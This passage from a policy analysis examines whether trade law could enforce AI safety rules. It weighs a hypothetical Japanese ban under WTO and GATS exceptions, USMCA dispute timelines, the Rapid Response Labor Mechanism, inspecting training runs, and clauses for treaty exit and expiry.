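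It would probably break Japan's market-access commitments too. Like most rich countries, Japan has promised to open computer services to foreign suppliers, and a WTO member may not limit the number of suppliers in a sector it has opened. In the *US–Gambling* case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that a complete ban counts as limiting the number of suppliers to zero.

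#### Why a regional agreement does not help

Article XXIV of GATT allows regional trade agreements for goods, and Article V of GATS allows them for services. A treaty that dealt only with AI safety would not qualify under either article, because an agreement has to free most of the trade between its members.

Putting the ban in a full trade agreement between Japan and its partners, such as the CPTPP, would not make it lawful either. Under Article V:4 of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)*, such an agreement must not "raise the overall level of barriers to trade in services" for outsiders in the sectors concerned. GATT has a similar rule for goods. Japan could therefore speed up approval for models from partner countries, but it could not use the agreement to justify a new barrier against American ones. Because the GATS limit applies to the "overall" level of barriers,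 Japan could argue that it had made up for the ban by opening the same sector in other ways, but it is hard to think of an opening large enough to offset excluding most leading suppliers.

#### Life, health and public order

Japan would have to rely on an exception. Article XIV of GATS allows measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life or health. A government worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has a serious argument under the exception for human life or health.

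Sekine considers the requirement that a measure be "necessary" the biggest hurdle for the EU's AI Act, and it would be a bigger one for Japan's ban. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade. It then asks whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. In *US–Gambling*, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States needed its ban to protect public morals and order. It also rejected the argument that the United States should have negotiated with Antigua first, because the outcome of talks was uncertain.

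The United States would suggest that Japan instead admit any American developer that can show it assessed its own training runs. Japan could reply that testing a finished model cannot prevent an accident during training. That reply would not answer the American proposal, which is to check each developer's conduct rather than test its products.

Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening words of Article XIV, which rule out arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The United States lost *US–Gambling* on this requirement because one of its statutes appeared to let American companies take online bets on horse races. Japan would have to apply its training rule as strictly to Japanese developers as to foreign ones.

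*US–Shrimp* is the closest precedent, because that ban also depended on another government's laws. The United States refused shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but not the way officials applied it. The WTO explains that the United States gave some countries, mainly in the Caribbean, technical and financial help and longer transition periods, but did not offer the same to the four Asian countries that complained. The Appellate Body also objected that American officials required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States. It further objected that they turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the exporting country had no certificate.

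The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. It made serious efforts to negotiate with the Asian governments, accepted programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and let in shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets even from uncertified countries. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's challenge to the revised ban.

Japan could defend its ban much better if it made the same changes: offering every non-member the same talks, help and deadlines, accepting different laws that achieved similar safety, and admitting individual developers that met the standard. But the last change would reduce the pressure on the United States to join the treaty, since OpenAI could keep its Japanese customers without any action by Congress. A trade measure that judges countries by their governments' conduct, as all four coalition proposals do, puts more pressure on governments than one that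 judges individual developers, but is harder to defend.

A deployment rule has fewer legal problems. If Japan tested every model before sale, wherever the developer had trained it, the rule would not discriminate by origin. Japan would mainly have to show that its tests were no more burdensome than necessary.

#### Public morals

Governments have considerable freedom to define their own public morals, but a WTO panel set limits on that freedom in January 2026. China had challenged American tax credits that paid clean-energy projects a bonus for using American steel and components. The United States admitted that the bonus broke WTO rules but argued that it protected public morals against China's conduct.

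The panel accepted forced labour and theft as moral concerns but rejected the defence. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, explain that the panel looked for a moral purpose in the law's text, history and design, but found an industrial purpose instead. The bonus excluded steel even from allies that shared American views on forced labour. The panel also pointed out that the United States itself pursues dominance in AI and semiconductors through subsidies. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, says the panel did not count economic or security concerns as moral ones.

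Japan's parliament would therefore need to write the safety purpose into the law. If ministers also promoted the ban as a chance for Japanese AI companies, American lawyers would quote them as evidence of protectionism. A general tariff on non-members' goods, like the one in Nordhaus's climate club, would be even harder to defend, because a duty on American wheat would not keep an unassessed model out of Japan.

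#### Security

GATS also has a security exception, which covers action taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked the transit of Ukrainian goods to Central Asia. The panel ruled in 2019 that a panel, rather than the government invoking the exception, decides whether an emergency exists, and that it must involve something like armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. The government then has wide freedom to choose its response, as long as the measure has a plausible connection to its security. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency.

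Galbraith and Wu expect the failure of the moral defence to make this exception more attractive. Sekine doubts that it would cover AI rules in peacetime, since political or economic differences are not enough. Japan could hardly claim an emergency in its relations with the United States, its main ally. The exception also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. A Security Council decision requiring the ban would therefore solve the problem, but the United States could veto it.

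### What a WTO ruling is worth now

If the United States won before a panel, Japan could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The United States blocks appointments to it. On 24 November 2026, the United States rejected a proposal by 132 members to fill the vacancies, the 102nd time they had made it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

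Lawyers call an appeal to this empty court an appeal "into the void". The head of the WTO's legal division had counted 25 by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States made one against the ruling on its clean-energy credits, according to Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026).

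By March 2026, 61 WTO members had joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitrators, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The arbitrators had resolved only two appeals, but in two years members had also let five panel reports take effect without an appeal. Japan and the EU take part, but the United States does not. China has taken part since 2020, although Galbraith and Wu list it as an outsider. So if China challenged Japan's ban, Japan would already have promised to accept the result. Appellate Body rulings would still matter because panels treat them as authoritative, as IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes.

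Appealing a ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases, would not protect Japan from American tariffs, because the United States often imposes them without waiting for the WTO. It has put extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on most Brazilian goods under Section 301, a US trade law. When Brazil asked for a WTO panel in November 2026, the United States objected. At present, WTO law does more to restrain governments that want to follow the rules than to protect them from a government that does not.

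### From a complaint to a penalty

Members of a trade agreement can write their own disputes procedure, and the USMCA's procedure does not allow appeals. For example, its three governments could add a duty to make developers assess large training runs, and Canada might then believe that the United States was letting one developer skip these assessments.

Canada would first ask for consultations. If these failed, it could request a panel after 75 days, which the United States could not block. The governments would have about a month to choose its members. The panel would have 150 days to write an initial report and another 30 for the final one. If the two governments could not agree on a solution within 45 days of the final report, Canada could suspend trade benefits. These deadlines, listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, add up to about eleven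 months.

The USMCA allows about seven months from the request for a panel to the final report, but some cases have taken longer. In the USMCA Secretariat's *Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement) Disputes*, the first dairy case took seven months, a case about solar panels eight, one about car parts twelve, and the dispute over Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn sixteen. With the stages before and after the panel, the process from complaint to penalty takes eleven to twenty months.

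Developers release models much faster than a panel can settle a dispute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that pace, a developer would have released three or four more models by the time Canada could act on a complaint about one, so a complaint about a single training run would be pointless. Canada would have a better case complaining that the United States repeatedly failed to enforce the rule, because that breach would probably still be going on when the panel reported.

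#### Is a tariff a sensible remedy?

The suspended benefits must have an effect equivalent to that of the breach. A panel can estimate the sales lost when a government keeps out dairy products, but a skipped risk assessment may cost exporters nothing. If nothing went wrong, the equivalent penalty might be close to zero, even if the training run had been extremely dangerous.

Arbitrators may allow only limited retaliation even when a violation has harmed trade. After *US–Gambling*, Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and WTO arbitrators allowed $21 million. Complainants may also have to prove that a violation affected trade. In 2017, a panel under the US trade agreement with Central America found that Guatemala had failed to enforce labour law at several companies, but it rejected the American complaint because the United States had not proved this.

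The USMCA's negotiators learned from that case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a panel now presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. An AI chapter could include the same presumption. It could also set the penalty in advance, perhaps as a share of the developer's sales in the complaining country, so that panels would not have to estimate the cost of a disaster that had not happened.

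Tariffs also affect only future conduct. They can give a government a reason to start enforcing its law, but they do not undo a training run or compensate anyone for a past attack. A more direct remedy would be to keep the model off members' markets until the developer had completed the assessment. This would cost the developer money immediately, but the developer could still use the model internally.

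### Penalties for a single factory

The USMCA already has one faster procedure, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, which targets the company at fault. It allows the United States to act against a single workplace in Mexico that denies workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. Mexico has a more limited right to act against workplaces in the United States, and Canada and Mexico have a parallel arrangement.

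| Stage | Ordinary complaint | Rapid Response complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, or the accused state's own review | 75 days | 45 days |
| Choosing the panel | About 30 days | 3 business days |
| Checking the petition and visiting the site | No such stage | About 5 weeks |
| Panel's decision | 180 days | 30 days |
| Wait before penalties | 45 days | 5 business days |
| Total | About 11 months | About 4 months |

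The complaining government may delay the final settlement of customs accounts for the factory's goods from the first day, which puts pressure on the factory because it does not know how much duty it will owe. If a panel finds a violation, the government can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits or impose penalties on its goods or services. After an earlier violation, the penalties can extend to related products from the same owner's other sites. After two earlier violations, the government can refuse entry to the goods.

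#### Results so far

The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States had used the mechanism in about 40 cases by August 2026. Most ended with an agreed plan or during the first review, and only six involved a panel. The United States lost the first panel decision, which concerned the San Martín mine (Kagan 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). That decision came eight months after the request for a panel, so deadlines slip under this mechanism too.

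Many workers have benefited from USMCA labor cases. Of 22 resolved cases counted by USTR (2024), 15 included back pay, 12 included reinstatements and 11 led to independent unions. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) found reinstatements in nearly two-thirds of the cases that had ended by mid-2025. But most cases begun since 2023 had not produced a new union or contract, and some common remedies, such as staff training and a company's promise to stay neutral, had not changed conduct for long. AI rules could have the same problem, because a developer could easily promise better procedures and hold a training course without lasting changes in its conduct.

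#### Would it work for a developer?

The procedure would adapt quite well to AI. It already covers services, and the United States has used it against a cross-border trucking company, according to USTR's *United States and Mexico Announce Course of Remediation at Transportista KAMU* (2026). An AI version should name the developer instead of the data centre, because a developer can move its next training run to another building or rent capacity from someone else. The rule on repeat violations already covers other sites with the same owner.

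The penalties would need more work because an AI company that sells access over the internet has no customs account for a government to hold open, and the strongest existing penalty, refusal of entry, applies only to goods. Drafters would have to add the power to suspend sales of a service. They could also let the complaining government delay a new model's release during the review, which would affect the company roughly as the customs delay affects a factory.

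Evidence would be harder to find than in a labour case, where a worker dismissed for joining a union knows it and can file a complaint. Outsiders may never learn that a developer skipped a risk assessment, so the mechanism would depend heavily on employees to report it. USMCA panels can accept anonymous testimony, and California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers at frontier developers.

The most serious obstacle is political. Most frontier AI developers would be American, so the United States would have to accept the kind of scrutiny that it negotiated for Mexico and largely avoided for itself in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, describe the mechanism as a response to one problem, labour rights for Mexican workers. Mexico can bring a claim against an American workplace only if the workplace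 is already under an enforced order of the US labour board, and Mexico has never brought one. No such mechanism exists between the United States and Canada.

The mechanism also depended on domestic law and money. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* attributes its results to the mechanism working together with Mexico's own labour reforms. The US Congress set aside $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out those reforms, and $30 million over eight years for monitoring. An AI mechanism would first need a law on AI training in each member state, and officials who could tell whether a developer had obeyed it.

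### Who would inspect a training run?

No trade agreement has inspectors for AI training. A USMCA panel can ask a government for documents and hold a refusal against it, but it can consult outside experts only if the disputing governments agree. Rapid Response panels can visit a workplace only with the host state's consent. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *USMCA Labor Enforcement Myth v Fact* (2019), visits are never unannounced and the company may refuse one. The panel can take a refusal into account.

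An inspection announced several days ahead may be enough for questioning workers about a union vote, but it would be a poor way to check a training run, because the developer could use the time to alter its records or move the work elsewhere.

Customs law has a somewhat stronger model. Under the USMCA, customs officers from one member can ask to visit a factory in another to check where it made its goods. If the factory refuses, its exports can lose their lower tariff. An AI chapter could similarly bar developers that refused an inspection from the other members' markets. This would work only on developers that wanted to sell in those markets.

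A chapter with a training rule would need several additions:

- **Advance notice.** Developers would have to report planned runs above the computation threshold. Otherwise inspectors would not know when or where to look.
- **Technical staff.** The USMCA's secretariat handles the paperwork of disputes. Somebody would have to examine training logs, compare them with a data centre's capacity and power use, and judge whether a risk assessment was adequate.
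- **A standing right of entry.** Members would give consent once, in the treaty, instead of before each visit.
- **Access to code.** The exception in the source-code clause covers regulatory bodies and courts, so it would have to include the inspectors too.
- **A narrower security exception.** Under Article 32.2 of the USMCA, a member may take any measure that it considers necessary for its essential security. The article has no list of emergencies like the one in GATS, so the United States could use it to refuse almost any inspection of a data centre.

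The last addition would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because some data centres do military work alongside commercial training.

### Changing the rule without a new treaty

An AI chapter could keep its computation threshold in a technical annex, as the CPTPP does with some of its details. The CPTPP's commission, made up of all its members, can change product-specific rules of origin and lists of government buyers by its own decision. Each member then completes any procedures its domestic law requires.

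An annex would save time only if the members agreed, because the commission decides by consensus. A single government whose country is home to a large developer could keep an outdated threshold in place for years. The Montreal Protocol has a better procedure for a fast-moving technology. If its parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the decision binds every party about six months later. Members of an AI agreement could use the same rule only to revise the threshold within a fixed range, which might reassure governments that would not accept majority decisions on anything else.

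### Leaving, and ending the rule on purpose

The USMCA runs until 2036 unless the members renew it, but any of them can leave on six months' notice, according to Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026).

An AI rule in the USMCA would therefore depend on disputes over cars, steel and dairy, because a government that left the agreement over tariffs would also end its AI duties. The link would also discourage a government from leaving over the AI rule alone, since it would lose its trade benefits. This advantage would disappear if the agreement let members withdraw from only the AI chapter.

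*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the only detailed study of how such rules should end. It considers a cap on the computation used in training, agreed by the NATO countries and China. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what must happen before the whole treaty can end. Most of their clauses instead cover a state that wants to leave early.

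Finke recommends a five-year term for the cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last years preparing for a rush of large training runs. Conditions based on safety research would reflect the danger better, but experts do not yet agree on what they should be.

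A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a non-member that acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond before their rival could use it. The USMCA's six months' notice would leave members bound for about two months after such a rival had finished building. But the longer notice would hardly restrain a member that planned to break away, because it could give notice on the day it started construction and then wait only about two months after completion before training without the rule.

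These arrangements matter most for a cap, which gives up possible benefits for as long as it lasts. A duty to assess large training runs is far less burdensome and has no obvious reason to end. Regularly revising its threshold matters more than setting an expiry date.

### Existing courts against missing inspectors

Finke assumes that the great powers would keep to a cap mainly to protect their reputations, because other members could do little to punish them. A trade agreement would add a material penalty, and its members would not have to create a court or negotiate the right to retaliate from scratch.

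Governments' compliance with USMCA rulings has been mixed. In December 2024, a panel found that Mexico had not based its restrictions on genetically modified corn on a proper risk assessment (CBAN, *CUSMA USMCA GMO corn panel decision summary*, 2024), and Mexico withdrew them within two months. The United States lost the case about car parts and had not changed its position more than two years later, yet neither Canada nor Mexico retaliated. A former American negotiator writes in Brookings' *The USMCA dispute settlement mechanism has been successful* that governments comply where compliance is "politically achievable", not because a treaty calls the result binding.

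The two cases suggest that a trade panel could influence a smaller member's AI policy more than US policy, where the need is greatest. Panels are also most useful for deployment rules, because a complainant can prove a breach by buying the product. To prove a breach of a training rule, governments would have to build an inspection system, as they would in any other forum.
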